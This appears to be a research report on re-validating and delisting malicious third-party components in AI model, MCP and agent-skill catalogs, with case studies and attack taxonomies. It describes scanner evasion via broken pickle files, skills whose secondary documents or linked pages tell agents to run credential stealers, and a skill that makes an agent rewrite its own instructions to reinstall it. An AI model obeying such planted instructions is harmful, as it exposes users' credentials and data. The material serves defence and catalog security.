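# Re-checking and removing third-party components in AI model and tool catalogs

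## What AI catalogs list and what a listing vouches for

Developers of AI applications usually use some trained models, tools or ready-made instructions made by other people, which they find in catalogs. A catalog is any list from which people, or AI agents acting for them, choose third-party AI components. It can be a public website, an interface that software queries, or a company's internal list of what its staff may use. A component is the listed item together with the files and services it depends on, and its entry in the catalog is a listing. The catalog's operator usually reviews or scans a component before listing it, and this admission check often happens only once.

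A component keeps changing after the catalog checks it. Its publisher may ship updates, hand the project to someone else or lose control of an account, so a component that was harmless when checked can turn malicious months later while still listed. Catalog operators therefore have to re-check the components they list and remove any that have become malicious. How hard this is depends first on what the operator holds.

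Most listings describe a model, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server or an agent skill. A model is a set of trained weights with the files needed to run it. An MCP server is a program that gives AI applications tools for tasks such as sending email or querying a database, through an open standard for connecting to outside systems. An agent skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent loads to do a task.

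### Catalogs that hold the files and catalogs that point to them

Hugging Face runs a large hub for models and can examine the files publishers upload because it stores them on its own systems. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, it scans every file for malware at each commit (each saved change) and warns users when the scanner marks a file as unsafe. A file without a badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so a missing warning does not mean the file passed. Publishers can also sign their commits cryptographically. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, a guide to a Python file format that can run code when a program loads it, the signature guarantees where a file came from but not that it is safe.

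ClawHub, the marketplace for skills that extend the OpenClaw agent, also stores what it lists. Users download a skill as a zip file, and the page for one publishing guide on ClawHub shows two scan verdicts of "Benign", one from the scanning service VirusTotal and one from OpenClaw. According to OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation*, the scan covers the published bundle, its metadata, its declared requirements and any suspicious instructions, and checks for mismatches between what a skill declares and what it appears to do. Users are still advised to install only what they "understand and trust", and ClawHub's *Moderation and Account Safety* states that the operators do not maintain or patch third-party code.

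The official MCP Registry, by contrast, stores no components. The Model Context Protocol project launched it as a preview in September 2025, and the charter of the working group that runs it describes it as "a metadata catalog, not a package registry". Each entry points to a JavaScript package on npm, to a Python package on PyPI, to a container registry (which stores programs packed together with everything they need to run), or to a remote server that the publisher operates and users reach over the internet. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) counted 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records in the registry in August 2026. Of those records, 73.1% listed a package and 35.9% a remote address, so at least 9% listed both and about 27% listed no package.

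The operator of a catalog that hosts files can rescan them whenever a better scanner appears, and can stop serving them. An index only links to files stored elsewhere, so its operator can remove an entry but not the files. Taking an entry out of the MCP Registry, for example, leaves the package on npm, where anyone who knows its name can still install it.

A company's list points to components and also records that the company has approved them. *Approved MCP server registry and lifecycle*, from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, defines such a list as a catalog of approved servers, kept so that agents connect only to servers that meet the organization's security and compliance requirements. In GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, an administrator can enter the address of an internal registry, according to GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS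 Code Insiders* (2025). Developers then see the approved servers, and a "Registry only" policy blocks all others when they try to run. GitHub later extended these controls to the command line, as described in *Copilot CLI supports custom registry based MCP allowlists* (2026).

The block offers limited protection. For programs on a developer's own machine, GitHub matches the server's ID against the list, which does not test the code behind the ID. According to its documentation, GitHub does not yet offer strict enforcement, which would stop people from installing unlisted servers. It recommends a centrally managed settings file as more secure.

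### What one entry contains

*The State of MCP Registries*, by the security company SafeDep, reproduces the full record that the MCP Registry returns for SafeDep's own server, `io.github.safedep/vet-mcp`. The record holds the server's name, a one-sentence description, links to the source code and website, and the version number, 1.12.16. Under "packages" it lists a container image on GitHub's container registry, tagged v1.12.16, and the arguments for starting it. The registry's software has added a status of "active", identical publication and update times on 10 December 2025, and a flag marking this as the latest version. An AI application can turn this record into a single command that downloads and runs the server.

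The operator can see who controls the name, where the program is supposed to be and when the publisher announces a new version. The registry doesn't hold the code, the program's dependencies or the tool definitions, which are the name, description and input format given to a model for each tool. The missing definitions matter because AI applications automatically add tool names and descriptions to the agent's prompt, and an attacker can hide instructions in them, as Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) point out in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. The census in *Same Name, Different Server* found no tool definitions in any of the 72,606 version records, since the registry's format has no field for them. An operator who wants to know whether a tool's description has changed since listing therefore has no earlier copy in the registry to compare it with.

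An entry can also identify a container image by its tag, a label that the image's owner can often move to a different image. SafeDep's entry uses a tag. Publishers may instead give a digest, a hash of the image's content, which identifies one exact image. Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that a version's metadata cannot change after publication, but this does not prevent a tag in that metadata from being moved to a different image.

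An entry for a remote server contains even less. The sample in Model Context Protocol's *Publishing Remote Servers* has a name, a title, a description, a version number and one web address. The software running at that address can change at any time without a new entry.

### What a publisher must prove

Before admitting a listing, the registry checks that the publisher is allowed to use its namespace. A publisher who logs in with a GitHub account may publish only under `io.github.` followed by the account name. To use an organization's namespace, the publisher must be an owner of that organization. According to Model Context Protocol's authentication guide, ordinary membership is no longer enough because any member could otherwise overwrite the organization's servers. A publisher with a domain can use a namespace based on it after placing a public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file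 on its website.

The registry's software then looks for a link between the name and the thing it points to. The strength of that link varies by package type, as Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* and its guide to remote servers describe.

| What the entry points to | Evidence that it belongs to the name | What the entry fixes |
|---|---|---|
| npm package | Server name in the package's `package.json` file | Package name and version |
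| PyPI or NuGet package | Server name in the package's README | Package name and version |
| Container image | Server name in an annotation on the image | A tag, or a digest if the publisher gives one |
| MCPB bundle (a file attached to a GitHub or GitLab release) | No ownership marker; the address must contain "mcp" | A hash of the file, which clients check and the registry does not |
| Remote server | None for the address | The address |

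Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* adds Rust packages to the list, with a marker in the README that has to stay visible.

All of these markers show who published something but not what the program does, and even their information about the publisher has gaps. SafeDep observes that typosquatting, registering a name that resembles a well-known one, is still possible. Several publishers may list the same remote server address under their own names, and the Model Context Protocol's guide warns consumers not to infer ownership or endorsement from a shared address.

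### From publication to installation

Suppose a developer wants to list parcel-tracker, a hypothetical MCP server that looks up deliveries. She uploads the package to npm, then submits an entry to the MCP Registry. To admit it, the registry's software checks only that she controls the name and that the package carries the matching marker. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the maintainers are responsible for authenticating names and hosting metadata. They can manually remove spam or malicious servers, but they leave security scanning to package hosts such as npm and to downstream catalogs.

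Those downstream catalogs are aggregators, which copy entries from another catalog, here about once an hour. Some are also subregistries, which serve their copy through the same interface as the official registry so that any compatible AI application can read it. The maintainers intend applications to use subregistries rather than the official registry directly. Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* gives reasons for running one, including offering only servers that a company has approved, adding internal servers that the public registry does not accept, and attaching ratings or security audits. An aggregator is responsible for whatever it adds. The sample entry in Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* shows a scan result of zero vulnerabilities and the scan date, 23 October 2025, which matters as much as the result.

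An employer may then review parcel-tracker and put it on the company list. When a user clicks "install", the AI application reads the entry, fetches the package from npm and starts it. The files never pass through the registry. Errico and colleagues note that Claude Desktop, Cursor and similar applications run such servers without a sandbox by default, so the program can reach the user's files and stored credentials.

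In this chain, npm's scan is the only check of the code that does not depend on the user's aggregator or employer. If parcel-tracker were a remote server, there would be no package host to run even that scan. About 27% of the version records in the 2026 census declare no package, so this is common.

### Why a listing looks like approval

In its September 2025 launch statement, the Model Context Protocol project called its registry "official" and a "single source of truth for MCP servers". Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft back it. The working group's April 2026 charter adds the aim of letting people install servers "with confidence". A newcomer can easily conclude from this that someone has checked the servers.

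The same launch statement described the entries as "self-reported information" from server maintainers and disclaimed all warranties for the preview. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells consumers they "should assume minimal-to-no moderation" and states that the maintainers will not remove a server for having security vulnerabilities. These statements are consistent with the launch language if "truth" refers to the record of which names exist and where they point, but "official" and "truth" may lead readers to think they describe the servers themselves.

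Errico and colleagues, who work for companies in security, compliance and MCP tooling, argue that the registry may therefore create a false sense of security. They write that publishers must prove they control a GitHub repository or a domain, but that listing involves no code review, security audit or malware scanning. Their example is Slack, which had no official MCP server when they wrote, although PyPI carried two unofficial packages named `slack-mcp-server` and `slack-mcp-server-v2`. The installation command does not show that Slack had no part in either package.

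Their account of the admission rules matches the project's own documentation, except that it omits the package markers, which also concern only ownership. They base their claim about what users believe on this example, not on a survey, so how many people make the mistake is unknown. The mistake seems likely, though, since neither the name nor the command gives a user any reason to doubt.

There is a reasonable case for the permissive design. The maintainers want to keep the registry open and let each marketplace or company apply its own standards, which suits a small group of volunteers and contributors better than vetting thousands of programs would. But this works only if someone downstream does the vetting. Errico and colleagues write that vetting in a company registry would require code review, dependency analysis, scans for malware and leaked secrets, and compliance checks, all repeated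 for every update. A listing in such a registry gives users much more assurance, but only about the exact version that the reviewers examined.

### The terms on one component

Suppose an employer reviews parcel-tracker 1.0.0 and adds it to the company list on 1 March. On 10 April the developer publishes version 1.1.0, which rewords a tool description. The change is harmless, but the component no longer matches what the reviewers saw. This is drift, which means any change in a listed component after admission, harmless or not.

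On 2 June a thief takes over the developer's npm account and publishes version 1.2.0, which copies delivery addresses to an outside machine. Because of the new version, the company's reviewers examine parcel-tracker again on 5 June. Re-validation means checking a listed component again after admission, and a trigger is the event or date that makes the check due. The reviewers find the theft and on 6 June they delist parcel-tracker, which means they withdraw it from the list so that staff can no longer choose it.

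Delisting a component does not uninstall the copies users already have. One employee installed version 1.2.0 on 3 June, and her copy keeps sending addresses until she removes it on 20 June. The exposure window is the time from a component becoming malicious until the last user is protected from it. Within this company it lasts 18 days, from 2 to 20 June, and 14 of those days come after the delisting.

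A colleague of hers had set his application to run only version 1.0.0, which kept version 1.2.0 off his machine. This is called pinning, which means fixing a component to an exact version or to a cryptographic hash of its content. A hash is stricter, because a version number is reliable only if the host refuses to replace files under an old number. Pinning would also have made him miss a security fix in version 1.1.0, had there been one. If parcel-tracker were a remote server, he would have had only an address and no files to pin, and whoever controlled the machine at that address would decide what ran there.

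## How malicious components come to stay in a catalog

In the parcel-tracker example, a thief took over a publisher's account and used an update to make a harmless component malicious. Malicious components also stay listed for other reasons. The admission check may miss code that was malicious from the start. Someone may change a web page that an agent reads on the component's instructions, or an attacker may register a publisher name that its owner gave up. Sometimes the operator learns that a component is malicious and still leaves it up. Since 2025, attackers have used most of these routes, and researchers have demonstrated the others.

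### The admission check misses malicious code

On 20 January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models to Hugging Face. Both were pickle files, which can run code when loaded, and Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either as unsafe. The hidden code connected to an outside machine and gave its operator control of the computer that loaded the file. Hugging Face removed both models in less than 24 hours. ReversingLabs (2025) announced the finding on 6 February.

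The scanner, Picklescan, marks a file as unsafe when it finds a function on its list of dangerous functions. PyTorch, a widely used program for building and running models, normally packs its files as ZIP archives, but these files used another compression format, which is probably why Picklescan raised no alarm. The pickle data inside was also broken partway through, which hindered the scan because Picklescan checks that a file is valid before it looks for dangerous functions. Python, however, carries out the instructions in a pickle file one by one as it reads them, so malicious code at the start of the file runs before Python reaches the broken part.

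ReversingLabs tested this explanation with its own file, which only wrote a line of text to disk. Picklescan warned about the intact version. The researchers then damaged the file by inserting a byte, and Picklescan reported an error but no dangerous function. Loading the damaged file still ran the code.

These two models probably harmed few people. Their unusual compression kept PyTorch's standard loading function from opening them, and neither copied the name of a popular model. The researchers thought they looked like tests of a new technique. But the researchers give no upload date or download count, so nobody outside Hugging Face can say how long the models were available or how many users downloaded them.

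Hugging Face then changed Picklescan to find threats in broken files. The two models had not changed since their upload, so a re-check limited to changed files would have missed them even with the improved scanner. Hugging Face's documentation describes a scan at each commit, but a publisher who has finished a model may never make another commit. If only commits trigger scans, the improved scanner will never check older files in such models.

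Researchers at the security company Checkmarx had already found another gap in Picklescan, whose list was missing some functions that could run code. Hugging Face could close these gaps for good by banning pickle files, but it has chosen to allow them and scan for abuse because so many developers use the format. Some malicious files will probably get through any such scan.

### The publisher makes a clean component malicious

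A publisher can also upload a harmless component, gain users and only then make it malicious. Security researchers call this a rug pull. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes one in detail. The attacker copied the skills that come with Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and offered them on skills.sh, a public registry of agent skills run by the hosting company Vercel.

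| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker sets up a GitHub organization with a name resembling Paperclip's and copies Paperclip's source code and skills into it |
| 5 July | skills.sh first shows installs for the copied skills, which are still clean |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the same repository |
| 11 July | The attacker adds malicious setup instructions to the skills |
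| 13 July | The attacker publishes a malicious package on PyPI, and defenders spot it in under two hours |
| 20 July | The attacker publishes another package on PyPI, and defenders spot it within the hour |
| 1 August | Zenity Labs finds the skills, which are still on the registry's trending list |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove the listings and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs |

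The main file of each skill described ordinary tasks and directed the agent to a secondary document only when Paperclip needed installing. The attacker put the malicious instructions in that document. Skill authors often split material this way so that an agent doesn't load everything at once. An agent that followed the setup document downloaded and ran a program that searched more than 100 locations for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, and sent what it found to the attacker. A reviewer who read only the main files would have found nothing wrong, even after 11 July.

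The registry showed more than 1.7 million installs for these skills by the time they were removed. This is not a count of victims, because Vercel counts installs rather than users and the total combines several skills that refer to one another. Several of them individually showed close to 300,000 installs, which suggests that many people installed the whole set together. An install also does no harm until an agent follows the setup instructions. Zenity Labs says it does not know how many victims there were.

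The attacker waited only six days after the first recorded installs before making the skills malicious, though The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes the attack as patient, with the skills staying clean while they built up trust. One of the skills had 2,264 installs on 5 July, so most of the 1.7 million installs probably came after the skills had turned malicious. The malicious skills remained available for 22 days.

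The PyPI packages and the skills came from the same attacker and sent stolen data to the same address. Defenders caught the packages within hours. Amazon's scanning service Inspector and the researcher Kamil Mańkowski reported the first, and Mańkowski reported the second. The skills, however, kept trending. Their setup document named a server on the domain that the packages used, so from 13 July a search of the listed skills for that domain would have led to the document, but apparently nobody ran one. Zenity's researchers found the skills about three weeks after the change because they were analyzing a large batch of skills before a conference talk.

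Zenity (2026) reported on 6 August that another malicious skill had been installed more than 250,000 times over several months and had reached the top 150 on one of the most popular registries. It also described a skill that directed the agent to rewrite its own standing instructions so that the agent would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it. Zenity sells agent security and released a free scanning tool with these findings, so it has a reason to stress how much other scanners miss. For the Paperclip skills, though, it published dates, file fingerprints and package names, which other researchers can check.

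Another rug pull, in September 2025, involved postmark-mcp, an MCP server on npm that let AI assistants send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. The developer had copied the code from Postmark's own MCP server on GitHub, and versions before 1.0.16 worked as promised. Koi Security, which found the attack, reports that version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

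The developer of postmark-mcp released all of its harmless versions in about two days, so the number of releases was not evidence of a long record. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reports that version 1.0.0 appeared on 15 September and that version 1.0.18 was out by 17 September. The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. Koi's account gives the impression of a much longer good record, because it says that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious and describes developers recommending the package to their teams.

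Koi's monitoring software flagged the change in behavior in version 1.0.16. Koi reported the package to npm and wrote to the developer, who did not answer but deleted the package before npm removed it. Snyk found it gone on 25 September, so the malicious versions had been available for about eight days. Installed copies kept sending emails to the developer until users removed them.

Koi estimated that the attack affected about 300 organizations, but admits this is a guess. It assumed that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each by a separate organization. The Hacker News reported 1,643 downloads in total. Some of those will have been versions before 1.0.16, and one person can download a package many times, so the number of victims is unknown and may be well below 300.

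A scan of version 1.0.0 would not have found the hidden copying, because it did not exist yet. A reviewer could still have asked who had published the package. Postmark says it had never put its MCP server on npm, so anyone who took the package for the company's own was already mistaken on 15 September. The false Paperclip organization was also visible before its skills turned malicious. However, copying open-source code is normal and legal, so an operator can't reject every copy. Checking the publisher's identity also would not help if the real publisher turned malicious or had its account stolen.

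### Outside content changes after the check

Both of those attackers had to change something they had published. A skill can also send an agent to a web page, and whoever controls that page can change it without changing the skill. The security firm AIR demonstrated this with a fake skill called brand-landingpage, which supposedly built web pages with Google's design tool Stitch.

The Hacker News (2026) describes how AIR made the skill look trustworthy. AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub collection that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. The maintainers accepted the skill after a few days, and it then appeared under the collection's star count. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

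The skill's files contained no malicious code, but they directed the agent to install software by following documentation at an outside address that AIR owned. At first, the address led to Google's genuine documentation. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a real attacker could have read files or moved data that the agent could access.

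The skill passed every scanner AIR tested it on, including tools from Cisco and NVIDIA and the ones skills.sh uses. These scanners examine the files in a skill but not the pages it links to. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, makes the same point and notes that the attacker could rewrite the address at any time after the scan.

One surviving scan result suggests that the problem starts even earlier. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an audit dated 23 April and published on skills.sh, gives a safe rating to a listing with the same name and outside address. The audit describes the address as the vendor's own domain and the download as a standard setup step, but Google's tool is at a different address. The scanner had picked up the only suspicious thing about the skill, but the audit attributed the address to the wrong owner. A reviewer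 who had looked up the owner could have stopped the skill before AIR changed anything.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and could have taken full control of all of them. The Hacker News warns that nobody has confirmed these claims and that AIR was about to launch a marketplace for vetted skills. The method is better supported than the numbers, because three weeks before AIR's disclosure the security company Trail of Bits got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners on skills.sh. AIR itself disclosed its demonstration, and The Hacker News gives no date for the skill's removal.

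Real attackers have also used outside content. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes malicious skills on ClawHub that sent Mac users to sites where anyone can post text. The attackers could change what those pages delivered without editing the published skill. Unlike postmark-mcp, such a skill gives the operator no new version to prompt another look, and its files would still match the copy that passed the check.

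### A publisher's name passes to someone else

People and programs usually refer to a model on Hugging Face by its publisher's account name followed by the model's name. If the publisher deletes the account, its name can become available again. In an attack called namespace reuse, an attacker registers that name and creates a model with the old model's name, so every program that still uses the old reference fetches the attacker's files. The model may have been safe for as long as the original publisher ran the account.

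Unit 42 showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025) that the problem also affected catalogs run by large cloud companies. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry let customers deploy Hugging Face models from those platforms' catalogs. The researchers searched the catalogs for models whose publishers had disappeared from Hugging Face, registered abandoned publisher names and uploaded models containing code that would give them access to the machine running it. Deploying those models from the cloud catalogs gave them that access on both platforms.

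A customer would have had little reason for suspicion, since the model appeared in the cloud company's own catalog under a familiar name. The catalog entry pointed to a name on Hugging Face, and it stayed the same when the name's owner changed. Google responded by scanning every day for models whose publishers no longer exist and marking them so that customers can't deploy them. The researchers attacked only their own deployments, so they harmed no customers. Their work shows that the attack was possible, but not whether anyone else had tried it.

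MCP catalogs have a related weakness. In *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six public registries and concluded that attackers could hijack a substantial number of them. They blamed registries that accept submissions without vetting them. This study too measured what attackers could do and did not count servers that had been hijacked.

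The official MCP Registry verifies names, but that would not necessarily prevent this kind of takeover. Publishers who log in through GitHub prove only that they control an account name when they publish, so someone who later obtained an abandoned name could, in principle, pass the same check.

### The operator leaves a known threat listed

ClawHub hosts its skills itself, so its operators can remove a malicious one without outside help. But in early 2026, malicious skills arrived faster than the operators removed them.

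OpenSourceMalware (2026), a site where researchers report malicious packages, dates the start of one wave to 27–29 January, when an attacker published at least four skills for cryptocurrency trading and social media trends. Each skill's convincing documentation, 500 to 700 lines long, told users that the skill would not work until they downloaded an additional tool, which was the malware. The researcher Paul McCarty published his report on 1 February and updated it on 2 and 3 February. By then he had found 386 malicious skills, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*.

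Koi Security (2026) separately audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious, about 12%. It attributed 335 to a single campaign. Many posed as cryptocurrency tools or YouTube downloaders, and others claimed to keep software up to date. Another 29 had names resembling ClawHub's own, to catch people who mistyped the name of its official program.

The counts of 341 and 386 should not be added together, because Koi and OpenSourceMalware were largely describing the same attack. Three of the four skills that OpenSourceMalware dates to January are also on Koi's list, and both teams traced skills to the same server address. Neither count measures how many people installed the skills.

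Koi sent ClawHub the full list so that the operators could remove the skills. McCarty had also reported his findings, and he said most of the skills were still available afterwards. The security company Snyk reported in *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* that on 3 February ClawHub removed a skill that posed as the marketplace's official tool. A variant called clawdhub1 was still available when Snyk published its report, and had nearly 100 installs.

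Koi's list of 341 names does not include clawdhub1, so an operator who deleted only the skills on that list would have left that skill online. The attackers had produced dozens of near-identical skills by varying a name or adding random letters to the end, so removing skills by name was bound to miss some. Searching for every skill that contacted the same server or asked for the same download would have caught more.

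By 16 February ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824. The count includes everything Koi had found since its first audit, and ClawHub may already have deleted some of those skills, so fewer may have been online at once. The malicious share of the skills Koi had examined may have fallen from 12% to under 8%. But the campaign Koi had publicly described had spread to every existing category on the marketplace, and new kinds of malicious skills had appeared, including fake security scanners.

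Koi says malicious skills stay listed because manual review cannot keep up once a marketplace has more than 2,000 skills. Koi sells a product that automates such checks, but the marketplace did nearly quadruple in size within weeks, which supports its explanation. The explanation fits new skills better than the ones researchers had already named, because for the named skills the operators only had to confirm the findings and delete the files.

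### Earlier cases from voice assistants and browsers

Catalog operators had seen several of these problems before AI agents became common. In 2019 the German firm Security Research Labs submitted harmless apps for Amazon's Alexa and Google Home and, after they passed review, changed them to eavesdrop on users or ask for their passwords. The changes did not trigger a second review. As with AIR's skill, the part that changed ran on a server outside the catalog.

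A browser extension can change owners after users install it. The developer of The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension with about two million users, sold it in 2020 to a buyer he did not identify. The buyer acquired the extension's name and the right to send updates to the browsers of people who had chosen it under the first developer. Google disabled the extension in February 2021 because it contained malware.

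### What a one-time check could have stopped

In the table, "one-time check" means a careful review when a component enters the catalog, with no later review. The last column separates what a scan of the files could have found from what a reviewer could have learned by asking who was behind the component.

| How the component came to stay listed | Documented case | Malicious on entry? | Could a one-time check have stopped it? |
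|---|---|---|---|
| The check missed malicious code | Two Hugging Face models, 2025 | Yes | Yes, with a better scanner than the one in use |
| The publisher made it malicious later | Paperclip skills, 2026 | No | A file scan could not. A reviewer might have noticed the look-alike publisher |
| The publisher made it malicious later | postmark-mcp, 2025 | No | A file scan could not. Asking Postmark would have exposed the impostor |
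| Outside content changed | AIR's fake skill, 2026 | No | A file scan could not. Looking up who owned the outside address could have |
| The name passed to a new owner | Abandoned model names in cloud catalogs, 2025 | No | No, because both the model and its publisher were genuine on entry |
| The operator left a known threat listed | ClawHub skills, 2026 | Yes | In many cases, but once the skills were listed only removal could protect new users |

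## How attack taxonomies classify these cases

Security researchers often label cases like the Paperclip skills using an attack taxonomy, a list that names and groups the things attackers do. With a label such as "rug pull", a colleague can recognize the kind of incident without reading the whole story, and shared labels let people compare reports. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38* that studies of MCP security have used "name collision" and "shadowing attack" for similar attacks, so anyone who counts attacks by name may count one kind twice.

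A taxonomy is mainly useful to catalog operators for finding missing controls. An operator can go through the entries and ask what would stop each attack or at least reveal it. This works only for problems that have an entry, so if the taxonomy doesn't cover malicious components that stay in the catalog, the operator gets no reminder to look for them.

### Four entries in MITRE ATLAS

The closest match to the cases on Hugging Face, npm and ClawHub is in *ATLAS* (2020), the American non-profit MITRE's public collection of attacks on AI systems. Its latest release is from July 2026. MITRE calls each method of attack a technique and files it under one or more tactics, which are the attacker's aims. It also grades each technique as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, where Realized means that attackers have used it in real incidents.

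| Entry | What the attacker does | Tactic | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (AML.T0109) | Publishes a legitimate component, gains users, then pushes a malicious update | Defense Evasion | Realized |
| Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool (AML.T0104, now AML.T0115.002) | Offers a malicious agent tool to the public | Resource Development | Realized |
| AI Agent Tool (AML.T0010.005) | Gets into a victim's system through a compromised tool | Initial Access | Realized |
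| AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation (AML.T0111) | Builds up downloads, stars and a record of real projects so that people trust a component | Defense Evasion | Demonstrated |

One incident can fall under several of these entries. In the postmark-mcp case, the malicious version 1.0.16 was a rug pull. AI Agent Tool describes how it reached users, and the Implementation form of AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110.001) covers what the code did. MITRE's example for the Implementation form is an email tool that silently adds a blind-copy recipient, and it cites Koi's report on postmark-mcp as the source.

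The July release no longer includes the number AML.T0104. On 31 July MITRE added a broader technique, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (AML.T0115), with separate entries for datasets, models and agent tools. The agent-tool entry repeats much of the old text. AML.T0058, an older number for poisoned models, is also gone. Both old numbers remain on the website of D3FEND, MITRE's separate collection of defensive techniques, for example in MITRE's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool*. Reports on the same kind of attack from May and September 2026 can therefore carry different numbers. Readers can match them only if the writers noted which release they used.

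MITRE's wording for the rug pull also leaves out cases that look the same to a catalog operator, because it describes an attacker who publishes both the harmless version and the later malicious one. In the parcel-tracker example, a thief took over an honest developer's account, so the better labels would be Valid Accounts (AML.T0012), for the use of stolen credentials, and AI Software (AML.T0010.001), for a compromised package. In both situations, the company's reviewers approved a good version and a bad one followed.

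AIR's fake skill fits even less well, because AIR did not update the skill but changed a web page that the skill directed agents to read. MITRE notes that content an agent retrieves directly from an attacker's website may count as Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078), which is not one of the supply-chain entries. Yet agents visited the page only because a listed skill directed them there. Reputation Inflation covers part of what AIR did, since the skill gained credibility from a popular GitHub collection. But MITRE's text is mainly about developers with a long record of their own, while AIR relied on someone else's record.

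MITRE's choice of Defense Evasion as the tactic for the rug pull is also a little odd. It defines that tactic as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, but it explains the rug pull by saying that people look hardest at a component when they first consider using it. The attacker is then avoiding an admission check, which may be a person reading code.

### The mitigations and case studies behind the entries

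MITRE links techniques to case studies and to mitigations, meaning defenses that may help. Operators need these links to find missing controls, but the rug pull has had few. PromptRiskDB's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull*, a third-party copy of ATLAS data from before the July release, shows no mitigations and one case study, postmark-mcp. MITRE's D3FEND page for the technique, also titled *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull*, has no defensive links either. D3FEND makes those links through the files, accounts and other objects that an attack touches, and nobody has yet entered any such objects for this technique.

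The parent technique, AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010), has more. PromptRiskDB shows three mitigations for it:

- an AI bill of materials, which is an inventory of the components a system uses
- verification of signatures on AI artifacts
- guardrails that look for harmful code in a model's output

The inventory would help after a rug pull, because a company can't protect a component's users without knowing who they are. Signatures would help much less, because a publisher who turns malicious signs the bad version with the same key as the good one, and the check passes. Signatures would still stop an outsider without access to the key.

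The July release also includes an exercise as a mitigation. For agent tools, MITRE recommends that an organization introduce an untrusted tool under controlled conditions to see whether its checks on source, integrity and permissions work. MITRE links this exercise to AI Agent Tool and to the parent technique, but not to the rug pull or to Reputation Inflation. As MITRE describes it, the exercise tests the admission check. An operator could run a harder version to see whether anyone notices when the test component changes a week after passing review.

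The one case study for the rug pull, postmark-mcp, is a weak example of the definition. Its harmless versions had only about two days to win users, although in PromptRiskDB's copy of the case study it became popular, reached more than 1,000 downloads a week and only then turned malicious. The Paperclip skills might be a better example, since they had somewhat longer to gain installs before the change. An operator who learned about rug pulls only from the definition would expect a long good record first, and might stop watching new components too early.

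### MCP-38 and OWASP

Shen and colleagues built their taxonomy, published in March 2026, from the MCP specification. They asked what an attacker could control or forge at each part of the protocol and compared the answers with existing frameworks. They then dropped any threat without documented evidence that someone had carried it out, in a laboratory or in practice. This left 38 threats in five categories.

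Entry MCP-16, "Rug Pull / Dynamic Behavior Change", belongs to Category III, on identity, trust and supply chain, which includes servers that change their behavior after an initial audit. The categories follow the type of countermeasure, which makes them more useful to a catalog operator than ATLAS's tactics. For identity threats, Shen and colleagues recommend signing the server's manifest, mutual authentication and content-addressable packaging, in which a package's address comes from a hash of its content. Of these, only content addressing helps against a rug pull by the original publisher, since a changed package can't keep its old address. It doesn't help with a remote server whose code the user never receives.

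The paper argues that no existing framework covers such threats well. Its comparison includes MITRE ATT&CK, the older collection for conventional attacks, but omits ATLAS, which weakens the claim. MITRE created the rug pull entry in ATLAS on 30 March 2026, the same month the paper came out.

The comparison includes the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026), a list of risks from a non-profit foundation for software security. Shen and colleagues find that MCP-16 falls into several of its entries, with no precise single match, although ASI04, which covers supply-chain vulnerabilities in agents, seems to fit a rug pull. One attack can involve several of the listed risks, as the Paperclip skills show. Their instructions redirected the agent, which resembles ASI01 (goal hijack), and the agent then ran a downloaded program, which resembles ASI05 (unexpected code execution).

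ASI04 is still the best single label for a catalog operator because it concerns where the component came from. On its own, it doesn't distinguish a component that was malicious on entry from one that changed later.

### Cisco, NIST and the agentic supply chain

Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, set out 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, along with separate taxonomies for MCP threats and supply-chain threats. Their examples of supply-chain attacks include attacks on model repositories and backdoored dependencies. They intend the framework to help teams plan security tests and decide which threats to spend money defending against first. It also covers the whole life of an AI system, up to incident response and remediation, so it has at least a stage where removing a bad component belongs.

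Chang and colleagues rate the supply-chain coverage of ATLAS, OWASP and NIST AI 100-2 as partial and that of their own framework as complete. The full marks they gave their framework on all seven dimensions are weak evidence of its quality, because they chose the dimensions and did the scoring themselves. Their rating of ATLAS also dates from December 2025, three months before MITRE added the entries for rug pulls and Reputation Inflation.

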